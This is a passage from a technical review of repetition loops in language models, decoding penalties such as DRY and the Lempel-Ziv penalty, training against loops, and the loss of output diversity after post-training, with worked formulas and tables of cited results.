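Instruction tuning made almost no difference, but the later stages removed nearly all the loops. This seems to contrast with the Phi-4 result, where reinforcement learning had no clear effect, probably because Liquid AI deliberately trained against loops. It treated looping responses as the worse ones in preference training and penalised repeated phrases during reinforcement learning. The figures come from Liquid AI's own prompts, so they can't be compared directly with the 76% that Pipis and colleagues found for a model of similar size. Still, they show that a reasoning model with about a billion parameters doesn't have to loop often.

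Liquid AI reports that an early version of a somewhat larger model, LFM2.5-2.6B, looped in 10.2% of its responses to hard mathematics and programming prompts. Further training to reduce looping lowered the rate to 1.4%.

Much larger models produce loops too. *Jais 3* (2026) describes a family of six reasoning models with 0.9 to 375 billion parameters, all of which had a training stage to discourage loops. The examples for this stage came from each model's own looping responses, so even the largest model must have produced some, although we can't infer how often.

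Independent measurements show that the problem extends beyond mathematics. *When Reasoning Supervision Hurts* (2026) trained three models to review short stories on 14 criteria, such as narrative pacing. One version of each model wrote its scores and reviews directly, and the other wrote out its reasoning first. The direct versions completed nearly all their reviews, but the reasoning versions failed 4,007 times across six test runs, and 88.6% of these failures contained loops. Both versions were trained on the same scores and reviews, so this is fairly direct evidence that the reasoning text brings the loops back.

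About 96% of the loops occurred on three criteria that require the model to list things. This agrees with Chen and Wang's finding that lists and tables cause more loops than prose. On 200 stories, the reasoning version of Qwen3-8B looped in 14.5% of cases with greedy decoding and 4.5% at temperature 1.0. The higher temperature slightly lowered the agreement between the model's scores and the reference scores, from 0.497 to 0.482.

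Counting only repeated text can also understate the problem. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) tested models with 26 and 31 billion parameters on three prompts that tend to provoke loops. It separates exact and approximate loops from responses that run out of tokens while the model is still correcting itself, without repeating a passage word for word. Such a response is just as useless to the reader, but it would normally count as free of loops under the rules of Pipis and colleagues and of Duan and colleagues.

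A search found no comparable loop rates for the leading commercial models of 2026. The closest evidence is from LoopBench, which tested commercial models from 2025. On tasks chosen to cause loops, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro looped in about 5% of cases with thinking enabled. Neither looped on AIME 2025 or SuperGPQA.

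## How developers keep deployed models out of loops

If a deployed model never seems to loop, its training may have removed the problem, or its settings may be preventing loops. Developers recommend temperatures at which loops are rarer, the software that runs the model can penalise repetition, and a service can stop a looping response and generate a new one. None of these measures changes the model itself, which would require further training.

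### Temperature advice for reasoning models

Ginart, Kodali and colleagues (2025) write in *Lempel-Ziv Penalty* that leading chat models mostly no longer need a repetition penalty, even with greedy decoding, and they credit better training. They say that two open reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B, still generally need a temperature of at least 0.5 to 0.7 to prevent loops.

*Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) reports similar advice from the developers, who recommend a temperature of 0.6 for DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B and 1 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. The developers say a higher temperature encourages the model to explore other lines of reasoning and helps it avoid loops. This fits Pipis and colleagues' finding that a higher temperature reduces loops without correcting their cause.

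Greedy decoding can still work for reasoning models when the task is short. Arthur gave seven of them 160 puzzles at temperature 0, each asking which of two explanations better fitted an everyday situation. People's accuracy was 78.8% overall, 82.5% on the puzzles DeepSeek-R1 got right, and 47.8% on those it got wrong. These figures imply that DeepSeek-R1 solved about 89% of the puzzles, so loops can't have spoiled many of its answers.

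In commercial systems, a model's own tendency to loop is harder to separate from the effect of its settings. LoopBench tested commercial models with their default settings, so the low loop rates it found for some of them reflect both. Ginart and colleagues note that even leading models sometimes loop in real products, such as the code editor Cursor, and at higher temperatures. To measure how much each safeguard contributes, researchers would have to switch the safeguards off one at a time, which outsiders often can't do with a hosted model.

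### Penalties on repeated tokens

Before a model chooses a token, it computes a score called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. Exponentiating the logits and rescaling the results to sum to one gives the probabilities. The repetition penalty, which dates from 2019, lowers the logit $\ell$ of every token that has already occurred. In its usual form, with a strength $\theta$ greater than 1, the new logit is

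$$\ell' = \begin{cases} \ell/\theta & \text{if } \ell > 0 \\ \ell\,\theta & \text{if } \ell \le 0. \end{cases}$$

There are two cases because dividing a negative logit by $\theta$ would raise it.

Suppose a token the model has already used has a logit of 5, and a new token has a logit of 4. With a penalty of $\theta = 1.2$, the used token drops to 4.17 and stays ahead, so greedy decoding repeats it. At $\theta = 1.3$, it drops to 3.85, and greedy decoding picks the new token. If these were the only two tokens, the probability of sampling the used one would be 73% without a penalty, 54% at 1.2 and 46% at 1.3.

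The same value of $\theta$ can be mild for one model and severe for another. Adding 10 to both logits leaves the original probabilities unchanged, because only the difference between the logits matters. But at $\theta = 1.2$, the used token's logit then drops from 15 to 12.5, well below the new token's 14.

The repetition penalty is the same whether a token has occurred once or a thousand times, and Ginart and colleagues say this is why it fails to stop loops. In Chen and Wang's tests, the typical next token of a long loop had a probability of at least about 0.998, which puts its logit at least 6.2 above any other token's. If its logit is 20 and the highest-scoring unused token has 13.8, the penalty needs a strength of about 1.45 to reverse their order. At such strengths, the penalty may also suppress spaces and full stops, which every text needs repeatedly.

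Two related penalties subtract from the logit instead of dividing it. The presence penalty subtracts a fixed amount from every token that has occurred, and the frequency penalty subtracts an amount that grows with the number of occurrences $c$:

$$\ell' = \ell - \alpha c.$$

At $\alpha = 0.3$, a word that has occurred ten times loses 3 logits, but a full stop that has occurred 200 times loses 60, so the model can almost never choose it. Reasoning models write thousands of tokens, so many common tokens become this unlikely. When Ginart and colleagues ran QwQ-32B with this setting and greedy decoding on an AIME problem, the model repeated one token until its penalty grew too large, then switched to another token and repeated that.

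### Where repetition is correct

These penalties apply both to loops and to repetition that the task requires. If a program stores a result under the name "total", a later line has to use the same name. With a logit of 5 for "total" and 4 for a name that has not occurred, a repetition penalty of 1.3 makes greedy decoding choose a variable that doesn't exist. A table also needs the same separators in every row. In arithmetic, a model that writes one digit per token must write 7 three more times to complete 7 × 111 = 777, and the penalty makes a wrong digit more likely each time.

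A stricter method, n-gram blocking, forbids any sequence of $n$ tokens from occurring twice. *Don't Repeat Yourself* tested both methods on Llama-3-70B-Instruct. The repetition penalty lowered the model's score on MT-Bench (a conversation test), which the paper attributes to penalising phrases that structure a chain of reasoning. Blocking lowered the MT-Bench score by nearly a full point, and the scores on MMLU (exam questions) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems) by at least ten percentage points each. A worked solution has to name the same quantities repeatedly, so a ban on repeated phrases can easily cause errors.

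### Penalties on repeated passages

Newer methods look for repeated passages instead of repeated tokens. *Don't Repeat Yourself* evaluates one called DRY, which checks whether the most recent tokens match an earlier passage and penalises only the token that would continue the match. If the match is $n$ tokens long and at least as long as a threshold $L$, DRY subtracts

$$\lambda\,\beta^{\,n-L}$$

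from that token's logit, where $\lambda$ and $\beta$ set the strength. With $\lambda = 0.8$, $\beta = 1.75$ and $L = 2$, for example, a match of two tokens costs 0.8 logits, a match of five costs 4.3, and a match of ten costs 70. Since the penalty keeps growing, it will eventually overcome any loop it can match.

DRY protects formatting by not matching across certain tokens, such as line breaks, colons and quotation marks. Removing this exception made wrong penalties on structural tokens more than 23 times as common.

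The main experiment used three instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and nine kinds of prompt. It measured how often a new token extended a copied run of at least four tokens and how long the text stayed free of loops.

| Method | Tokens that extend a copied run | Loop-free length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 12.4% | 100.1 |
| Random changes, as frequent as DRY's | 12.1% | 88.1 |
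| Presence penalty | 11.2% | 98.8 |
| Frequency penalty | 9.7% | 134.5 |
| Repetition penalty | 8.3% | 137.1 |
| DRY | 6.5% | 106.8 |
| n-gram blocking | 4.3% | 101.6 |

DRY nearly halved copying, and randomly changing the logits in a control did not have the same effect. But the repetition and frequency penalties kept the text free of loops for longer than DRY did.

The copying rate also includes repetition that belongs in the text, since some prompts asked for song refrains, repeated labels or exact copies. DRY roughly halved the copying rate on these prompts, so it may have removed some repetition the user wanted, although it left much more of that repetition intact than blocking did.

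DRY also roughly halved copying in compressed versions of Llama-3-70B-Instruct and GPT-OSS-120B, so training alone had not eliminated repetition in these larger models. It caused no measurable loss in the Llama model's performance on MT-Bench, MMLU or GSM8K. Popular programs for running open models, including llama.cpp and text-generation-webui, now offer DRY, so two people running the same model may see different amounts of repetition.

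The Lempel-Ziv (LZ) penalty takes its measure of repetition from file compression. A Lempel-Ziv compressor stores a repeated passage as a pointer to its earlier copy, giving the distance back and the length. A token that continues the copy therefore adds almost nothing to the compressed size, while an entirely new token adds many bits. The method of Ginart and colleagues multiplies the added bits, $\Delta$, by a strength $\alpha$ and adds the result to the token's logit. Leaving out terms that are the same for every token, they derive

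$$\Delta = \begin{cases} \log_2 V & \text{if the token is not in the recent text} \\ \log_2 \delta & \text{if it occurred } \delta \text{ tokens back but continues no copy} \\ \log_2\!\left(1 + \dfrac{d-l-1}{l\,d}\right) - 1 & \text{if it continues a copy of length } l \text{ from } d \text{ tokens back,} \end{cases}$$

where $V$ is the size of the vocabulary. They searched the previous 512 tokens and set $\alpha$ to 0.15. With a vocabulary of 128,000, a token that is absent from those 512 gains about 2.5 logits, and one that last occurred 64 tokens back gains 0.9. A token that continues a ten-token copy from 50 tokens back loses 0.13. Common words can therefore recover as they move further into the past, which the older penalties don't allow.

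Tests of the LZ penalty used QwQ-32B and R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on AIME problems and GPQA science questions, with up to 24,000 tokens per answer. The LZ penalty removed practically all loops, even under greedy decoding, without lowering accuracy. With the best repetition penalty found, loops still occurred in up to about 4% of answers at low temperatures. The frequency penalty failed badly even at low strengths. The LZ penalty slowed a 32-billion-parameter model by 0.03%.

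The formula suggests that the LZ penalty prevents loops rather than breaking them. At the settings Ginart and colleagues use, the length of the copied passage changes the penalty by at most 0.15 logits, although they say its strength rises quickly with length. Most of the effect comes from favouring tokens that have not occurred recently, and the penalty can change the gap between two tokens by at most about 2.7 logits. Under greedy decoding, a loop whose next token leads by 6.2 logits would continue, so the penalty probably has to act before the repetition becomes that strong. It also can't detect a cycle much longer than 512 tokens, such as a long argument that a model keeps restarting.

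Ginart and colleagues acknowledge that the method may do worse when a user asks for repetition, such as the letter "a" written 100 times. They didn't test it on programming or tables, where wanted repetition is much more common.

### Training against repetition

The unlikelihood training of Welleck and colleagues builds a penalty into the model's training. At each position, the loss combines the ordinary likelihood term with a term for unwanted tokens:

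$$-\ln p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \;-\; \alpha \sum_{c \in C_t} \ln\big(1 - p(c \mid x_{<t})\big).$$

Here $x_t$ is the correct next token, $x_{<t}$ is the text before it, and $C_t$ contains every token that has already occurred, except the correct one. Suppose the training text continues "the cat saw the" with "dog", and the model gives "dog" a probability of 0.3 and "cat" 0.6. The likelihood term is 1.20 nats, and at $\alpha = 1$ the term for "cat" adds 0.92. If the probability of "cat" falls to 0.3 and "dog" stays at 0.3, the term for "cat" falls to 0.36 and the likelihood term doesn't change. The loss therefore trains the model to avoid the wrong repetition even when it can't yet predict the right word. If the correct next word is a repetition, the loss doesn't penalise it.

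This version still trains only on human text. A second version has the model greedily continue an opening for 100 tokens, then lowers the probability of every token that belongs to a repeated phrase. It needed only 1,500 updates, about half of which used ordinary training to preserve the model's other abilities.

| Training | Rep-4, greedy | Rep-4, beam search | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 0.442 | 0.523 | 25.64 |
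| Unlikelihood on human text | 0.283 | 0.336 | 26.91 |
| Unlikelihood on the model's own text | 0.137 | 0.019 | 25.42 |
| Both | 0.058 | 0.013 | 26.72 |

Training on the model's own text reduced repetition much more than training on human text did. It also lowered rep-4 in a GPT-2 model from 0.506 to 0.042. With beam search, crowdworkers preferred text from the model trained both ways to the baseline's text in 82% of comparisons. They preferred it to text generated by the baseline with top-p sampling in 59% of comparisons, which was not a statistically significant difference, though a small group of language researchers preferred it in 83%.

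There seems to be no public record of a current large model trained with the unlikelihood loss itself, but some developers, including Liquid AI and the developers of Jais 3, train against loops in other ways. Liquid AI, for example, penalizes repeated phrases during reinforcement learning. At least for these models, part of the improvement comes from deliberate training rather than decoding settings.

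A reward penalty for looping helps most on hard problems. Suppose a model writes four wrong solutions to a problem, and one gets stuck in a loop. If the reward depends only on correctness, all four score 0, and an algorithm that compares them gets no training signal from the problem. Subtracting 0.5 for the loop brings the average to −0.125. The looping solution is then 0.375 below the average and each of the others is 0.125 above it, so training discourages the loop even though no solution was correct. Many reasoning models loop most on hard problems, where all the solutions in a group are also most likely to be wrong.

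A training reward that penalizes repetition could also discourage useful repetition, but less bluntly than a decoding penalty, which applies the same formula whether or not the repetition is useful. If the correct answer needs a repeated variable name, the reward for correctness can outweigh the repetition penalty during training, and the model can learn when repetition is useful.

Preference training on looping examples has also reduced looping in models that read text from images. daily.dev, a news site for programmers, summarises a 2026 post on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, that describes instruction tuning followed by DPO with looping outputs as the rejected responses. According to the summary, DPO reduced loops by 37% to 88% across five models, compared with the same models after instruction tuning alone. Instruction tuning can itself add loops. In a 3-billion-parameter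 Qwen model, it raised the loop rate from 0.60% to 3.23%, and DPO then lowered it to 1.41%. The finished model read documents much more accurately than the original but still looped more often.

### What loops cost in production

A looping response usually runs until it reaches the token limit, so even a low loop rate can waste a lot of compute. Suppose an ordinary response has 500 tokens and the limit is 8,192. If 3 of 100 responses loop, they account for about a third of all the tokens generated. Long responses also take up memory on the graphics processor (GPU), which can then handle fewer requests at once, and they slow the other requests down.

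A Hugging Face post describes a batch of text-recognition work that took 7.3 minutes. The researchers estimated that it would have taken 4.2 minutes if the looping requests had been of average length. By that estimate, the loops made the batch about 74% longer. According to daily.dev, the post reports that loops in fewer than 3% of requests lengthened the batch by over 42%, but 42% is the share of the time that removing the loops would save. This was the worst of three batches, and the estimated savings in the other two were about 10% and 4%.

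In the worst batch, the last looping requests finished nearly three minutes after all the normal ones, which accounted for much of the delay. A service that receives new requests continuously could use the spare capacity during that time, so its losses would probably be smaller.

Loops can also contribute to outages. In *Engineering Insights*, LlamaIndex traces several isolated disruptions of its document-reading service, LlamaParse, to repetition loops and a second kind of model error. It adds that model failures were not the only cause, and that its own systems had often failed to allow for changes in traffic.

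A service can watch for repeated text, stop the response and try again, but the check and the retry both take computing time. Detecting loops before the text repeats could save more computing time, though the CUSUM detector of Duan and colleagues would also stop many normal responses. Retrying with greedy decoding and the same input should normally produce the same loop, so the service has to change the temperature, the prompt or the model. If the retry succeeds, the user sees a slower answer and can't tell that the model looped.

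## What is lost in diversity

Chat models seem to loop less than base models within a single answer, but they may give nearly the same answer to everyone who asks the same question. A reader who sees only one answer can't detect this repetition, so researchers draw many outputs for the same prompt and compare them.

### Measuring variety across outputs

Distinct-n measures shared wording across a pool of outputs by dividing the number of different n-grams by the total number of n-grams. If a model answers the same prompt with "time is a river", "time is a river" and "time is a thief", the pool has nine 2-grams, four of them different, so distinct-2 is 0.44. But no answer repeats a 2-gram within itself, so rep-2 is 0 for each.

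Distinct-n counts a paraphrase as new, although "the hours flow past like a stream" would add no new idea to this pool. To compare meaning, researchers use an embedding model, which converts each text into a vector so that texts with similar content have vectors pointing in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and close to 0 if the texts are unrelated.

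For problems with checkable answers, pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

*Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (Kim, Shrestha et al., 2025) gives an example with three questions. One model solves two of them with probability 0.9 and the third with probability 0.003, and another model solves all three with probability 0.5 each. The first model is more accurate on a single attempt (60% against 50%), but its average pass@256, the chance of solving a question at least once in 256 attempts, is only 85%, while the second model's is almost 100%. Training can therefore make a model more accurate on a single attempt but less able to solve some problems that it could once solve with repeated attempts.

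### Mode collapse in text-davinci-002

The 2022 post *Mysteries of mode collapse*, an early description of the loss of variety, compared davinci, an OpenAI base model, with text-davinci-002, a version that follows instructions. When asked "are bugs real?" at temperature 1, text-davinci-002 almost always replied that there is no one answer, and it often gave its tokens probabilities above 99%. The base model's replies varied widely. When asked for a random number between 0 and 100, davinci gave fairly even probabilities, with a slight preference for 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. The post calls this strong bias towards particular outputs "mode collapse".

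Its original title attributed mode collapse to RLHF. The author later added a correction, after several credible sources said that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF. OpenAI had said only that the method was similar to RLHF but slightly different, and that it used the same human feedback data. The observations are still valid, but they can't show what RLHF does. They suggest that more than one kind of post-training can cause mode collapse, which fits the later finding that instruction tuning alone lowers entropy considerably.

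The post also gives evidence that mode collapse differs from sampling a base model at a low temperature. Raising the temperature to 1.4 made little difference, and at 1.9 the text turned to nonsense before it had moved far from the usual reply. When some words in a reply were changed, the model usually returned to the same ending. The model's ranking of random numbers also seemed unrelated to davinci's, whereas a change of temperature would not change the ranking.

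These are hand-picked examples from one model, so they don't show how common the problem was. They also don't show that repetition only moved from within a text to across texts. In one example, text-davinci-002 copied a summary from its prompt nearly word for word, which davinci did not tend to do, so the tuned model could be more repetitive in both ways.

### Base and aligned versions of Llama 3.1

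*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk et al., 2024) reports a controlled comparison of supervised tuning and RLHF. Lanchantin and colleagues cite it as one of several papers that found a substantial loss of variety after RLHF, despite the KL penalty.

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base models with four aligned versions of each, which differed in their post-training. Three came from Tulu 3, an open post-training recipe, and the fourth was Meta's instruct model.

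They first asked each model for a random integer from 0 to 10 and collected 1,500 valid answers. The aligned models gave 7 far more often than any other number, and Meta's version gave it most of the time. By a standard measure, the aligned models' answers were roughly ten or more times as far from a uniform distribution as the base models' answers. The base models also gave 7 most often, though by a much smaller margin, so post-training seems to have amplified an existing bias.

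West and Potts then asked for ten random integers in one answer. Here the aligned models used the eleven numbers much more evenly, and at 70 billion parameters all three Tulu versions were closer to uniform than the base model. But their most common sequence had no repeats, which happens only about once in 650 sequences when ten numbers are drawn at random from eleven. Random sequences typically contain three repeats, as did those from the base models.

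This is probably the clearest example of repetition shifting from within one text to across many texts. The aligned models avoid repeating a number within an answer, even when a random sequence would repeat one, but they give the same number in answer after answer. Holtzman and colleagues had already found similarity across texts in GPT-2's greedy output. Ordinary sampling restored variety in GPT-2, but the aligned models still answer 7 when sampled at random.

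Predictability is also a disadvantage in games. In hide and seek, the model chose one of seven hiding places each round, and a program searched the place to which the model gave the highest probability. A perfectly random player would escape 85.7% of the time. In rock-paper-scissors, the program played the move that beats the model's most probable one. A perfectly random player would win as often as it lost, for a net score of 0.

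| Version of Llama 3.1 | Hide and seek won, 8B | Hide and seek won, 70B | Rock-paper-scissors net, 8B | Rock-paper-scissors net, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 66.9% | 75.5% | −21.6 | −15.0 |
| Tulu, instruction tuning | 40.9% | 53.1% | −25.4 | −21.3 |
| Tulu, DPO | 25.0% | 34.9% | −34.9 | −34.0 |
| Tulu, full recipe | 22.4% | 33.2% | −40.1 | −33.6 |
| Meta's instruct model | 43.5% | 31.0% | −36.9 | −50.1 |

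The base models did best in every column. With instruction tuning alone, the models scored more than 20 points lower in hide and seek, and the Tulu versions with preference training scored even lower. The program is a tough opponent because it reads the model's probabilities directly, which a human player couldn't do. The aligned models were also more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss, which a human opponent might notice.

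West and Potts also held a small poetry contest with human judges. The base models wrote the most original poems in every case, while the aligned models' poems seemed pleasant at the expense of originality. The contest's small scale makes it weaker evidence, but it suggests that the loss of diversity extends beyond numbers and games.

### Sameness within and between chat models

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests based on real conversations, such as writing a motto for a social media page. Each model answered each request 50 times at temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.9. The paper reports 25 of the models in detail. For 79% of the combinations of model and request, the average similarity between the 50 answers was above 0.8, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for randomly paired answers from the whole collection.

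Answers from different models were almost as similar as answers from a single model. Average similarity between two models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used phrases such as "sleek, without compromising" to describe an iPhone case, and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen produced the same nine-word motto. Asking several models instead of one may therefore add less variety than people expect.

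Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that these similarities are hard to interpret without a better comparison. Any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic, a language and probably a format, which raises their similarity even if their ideas differ. Jiang and colleagues themselves describe the random pairs only as a reference for the scale.

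To estimate this effect, Schaeffer and colleagues took answers from 43 of the original models and looked for pairs that answered the same request with different ideas. They separated the ideas in two ways, by clustering the embeddings and by having a language model label each answer. With clustering, the median similarity of such pairs was 0.72, and 32% of them exceeded 0.8. With labels, the median was 0.70, and 20% exceeded 0.8. In the original study, 61.2% of pairs exceeded 0.8 even with min-p, a sampling method meant to increase variety. An excess therefore remains, but it is much smaller than it appears in the comparison with random pairs. Even this comparison is flawed, because a varied set of human answers would also contain some pairs with the same idea.

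The two papers also disagree about the best-known example. Jiang and colleagues asked models for a metaphor about time and saw two groups of answers in a two-dimensional plot, with "time is a river" in the larger group and "time is a weaver" in the smaller. Schaeffer and colleagues labelled what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 90.2% of the original models' answers and weaving in only 3.3%, and the rest contained many rarer comparisons. A river appeared in 80.5% of 750 answers from 15 newer models made by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI.

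This corrects the description, but the answers are still highly concentrated. Some of the newer models listed several metaphors instead of choosing one. Among the 617 answers that used a single metaphor, the effective number of metaphors (the exponential of the entropy) was 1.86. Time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics Schaeffer and colleagues tested, so answers on other topics may vary more.

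Neither study shows how much people's answers would vary. People have compared time to a river since ancient times, so a model that does the same may be faithfully imitating its training text. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three prompts but discarded them because they suspected that most had come from language models. The two studies also lack matching base models, so they don't show how much of the similarity in chat models' answers comes from post-training. West and Potts provide better evidence on that point.

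Jiang and colleagues leave the cause open, but their human ratings suggest that reward models may contribute. They had 25 people rate each of 750 answers and compare 500 pairs, and the raters often disagreed about which answer was better. Reward models' scores matched the average human rating much less closely among answers of similar quality. If a reward model mistakenly scores one of two equally good answers 0.4 higher, RLHF will favour it about as strongly as an answer that 60% of raters prefer. Training can therefore remove variety that the raters never objected to.

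### Repeated attempts at checkable problems

In mathematics and programming, lost variety could mean that a model no longer finds solutions it used to find. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem, before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. For mathematics, it compared base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families (7 to 32 billion parameters) against copies trained with GRPO to produce correct answers, using six sets of problems.

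The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them on every problem set as the number of attempts grew to tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained copy when both had 128 attempts. In another comparison, the trained model started nearly 30% ahead but eventually fell behind.

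With so many attempts, a base model could guess the right number by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning for the hardest problems a model had solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems and the trained model for 23 of 25, so luck does not seem to explain the result. The trained models' solutions also already had a reasonable probability under the base models. Yue and colleagues conclude that this training makes good solutions more frequent but adds no new kinds of reasoning, and leaves the model unable to solve some problems.

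Kim and colleagues repeated the test on two smaller Qwen2.5 models with 256 responses per question. The results for 500 test problems were:

| Model | Accuracy of one response | Accuracy of the majority answer | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, base | 60.6% | 72.0% | 97.2% |
| 1.5B, after reinforcement learning | 74.2% | 80.8% | 97.0% |
| 3B, base | 54.9% | 76.5% | 95.8% |
| 3B, after reinforcement learning | 63.6% | 79.5% | 95.8% |

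They also measured how varied the final answers were. For each question, they grouped the 256 responses by final answer and computed the entropy of the groups. If half the responses give 12 as the answer and half give 15, the entropy is 0.69 nats, no matter how differently the solutions are written. The entropy fell noticeably after training at every level of difficulty, including on questions that the base model almost never solved. On those questions, the trained model repeated the same wrong answer more often.

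Kim and colleagues attribute this to how GRPO trains a model. Suppose a model solves a question in 2 of 256 attempts. If a training step draws eight responses, all eight will be wrong 94% of the time, and the model then learns nothing about that question. Easier questions determine the update instead, which can make the rare correct solution to the hard question even rarer.

Kim and colleagues' evidence that training removes solvable problems is weaker than their evidence that it doesn't add them. Of 18 questions that the 1.5-billion-parameter base model had solved between one and four times in 256 attempts, three had no correct response after training. But a model that solves a question once in 256 attempts on average has a 37% chance of failing all of the next 256, even if the model hasn't changed. We would therefore expect a few such losses by chance, and pass@256 hardly changed in either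 model.

Kim and colleagues partly disagree with Yue and colleagues about whether training adds anything new. Fine-tuning the 1.5-billion-parameter base model on its own correct responses raised test accuracy by only 0.8 points, while fine-tuning it on the trained model's correct responses raised accuracy by 11.6 points, about as much as reinforcement learning did. Kim and colleagues conclude that the trained model writes good responses that were absent from the base model's distribution. The two findings may be compatible, because a kind of solution that appears once in 100,000 responses is missing from any sample of practical size, though the base model can still produce it.

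*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) contradicts Yue and colleagues in its title, which claims gains beyond the base model. Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to current methods and think larger training runs or better exploration could change it.

Fine-tuning on another model's solutions can produce the same pattern as reinforcement learning. Kim and colleagues also fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter model on solutions from the larger QwQ-32B, using only questions that the small model could already solve. It became more accurate on single attempts, but the base model caught up as the number of attempts grew. By contrast, a model that DeepSeek distilled from 800,000 responses reached a pass@256 of 70.0% on AIME 2025, compared with 56.7% for the base model. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to new mathematical knowledge in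 DeepSeek's data, although DeepSeek also used far more data.

### Where less variety is better

Someone who asks an arithmetic question wants the right answer and gains nothing from getting different answers on different attempts. In Kim and colleagues' results, a single response from the trained 1.5-billion-parameter model was right more often than the majority answer from 256 base model responses (74.2% against 72.0%), so training saves a great deal of computation on such questions.

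A high pass@k is useful only if there is a way to pick out the correct attempt. A programmer can run tests on 256 programs, but a chat user usually sees one answer and can't easily check it. Yue and colleagues use pass@k to find the limits of what a model can do, not to measure its practical value. For everyday questions with one right answer, the fall in answer entropy is mostly a benefit.

Variety matters more during further training. *PRISM* (2026) points out that such training stalls once a model's attempts have become variants of the same solution. A model released to give single answers may therefore need less variety than one still in training.

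### Recovering variety by training

Soft Preference Learning, the method of Slocum and colleagues, splits the KL penalty and gives the reward for entropy its own weight, $\alpha$, while $\beta$ only keeps the model close to the reference model. At the optimum, the probability of a whole response is

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{DPO}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha},$$

where $\pi_{\text{DPO}}$ is the optimum of ordinary DPO with the same $\beta$. The ratio $\alpha/\beta$ acts as a temperature on complete responses. If DPO makes one response 10,000 times as probable as another, a ratio of 2 reduces that to 100 times. The order of the responses stays the same, so the best one remains the most probable.

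Ordinary temperature is applied to each token separately, so every step adds another chance of sampling a nonsensical one. In one of Slocum and colleagues' examples, a DPO model wrote two stories about a doctor, and both featured a Dr. Amelia who cares for her father. At temperature 1.4, the model's stories varied more, but one broke down into fragments of computer code. A model trained with a ratio of 2 wrote readable stories about two doctors with different names.

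A broader test compared a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained with Soft Preference Learning to one trained with DPO, using 16 responses to each of 500 prompts. Pairing three measures of quality with three of variety gave nine ways to measure the trade-off between them. Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off than DPO with a higher temperature in all nine, and in six it also beat DPO with top-k, top-p and min-p sampling.

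In mathematics, ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium problems. On hard GSM8K problems with 128 attempts each, Soft Preference Learning beat ordinary DPO by 10% and DPO with a raised temperature by 4%. It needed only 84 attempts to match what ordinary DPO achieved with 128. We would expect this pattern if variety helps mainly when the most likely approach fails.

Lanchantin and colleagues change the training pairs instead of the penalty. Their method, Diverse Preference Optimization, samples many responses to a prompt, then trains the model to prefer the most unusual good response over the most typical bad one. When they asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for 10,000 random character descriptions, it named more than 10% of the characters Astrid. Their method made the names, cities and occupations more varied by up to 30.07% on average, while ordinary DPO made them less varied. Both methods show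 that preference training doesn't have to reduce a model's diversity as much as it usually does, though both tests used fairly small models.

### Recovering variety by prompting

Users can't retrain a commercial model, but changing the prompt may help. Schaeffer and colleagues had their 15 models write metaphors using five rewordings of the prompt, including one that asked the model to consider what most language models would write and then do something else. All five made the embeddings more varied overall. Among the answers that a labelling model could classify, the share expressing the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% with the strongest rewordings. However, the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which was not statistically significant, and the share of answers that the labelling model couldn't classify roughly doubled. The rewordings may therefore have produced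 stranger wording more than new ideas.

In Verbalized Sampling, a 2025 method described in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the user asks the model for several answers, say five jokes about coffee, with a probability for each, then draws one at random according to those probabilities. The rationale is that human raters favour familiar text, so preference training pushes the model towards the most typical joke. Asking for a whole distribution is supposed to bring back less typical ones.

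It is less clear that the probabilities help. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared Verbalized Sampling with simply asking the model to list all its answers. The test used simple questions with many possible answers and measured how much of the range of answers each prompt covered. With up to 100 answers per question, the coverage was:

| Prompt | Llama 8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| List of answers | 92.4% | 92.8% |
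| List of answers with probabilities | 93.8% | 87.2% |
| List of answers, as a system instruction | 83.0% | 76.3% |
| Original Verbalized Sampling prompt | 89.3% | 77.6% |

The original prompt did worse than the plain list in both models. Adding probabilities helped in three of the four direct comparisons but hurt GPT-4o in the fourth, so most of the benefit probably comes from asking for many answers at once. That fits West and Potts's experiment with random numbers, where the aligned models gave the same number in separate answers but rarely repeated a number within a list. When a model writes a list, it can take into account the answers it has already given, which it can't do across separate samples.

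## What is lost in calibration

Post-training makes models repeat their wrong answers more often, as Kim and colleagues found on questions that the base model almost never solved. A chat model can therefore give the same answer in 95 of 100 attempts and still be wrong, and a high probability may be a worse guide to correctness in a chat model than in its base model.

### Measuring calibration

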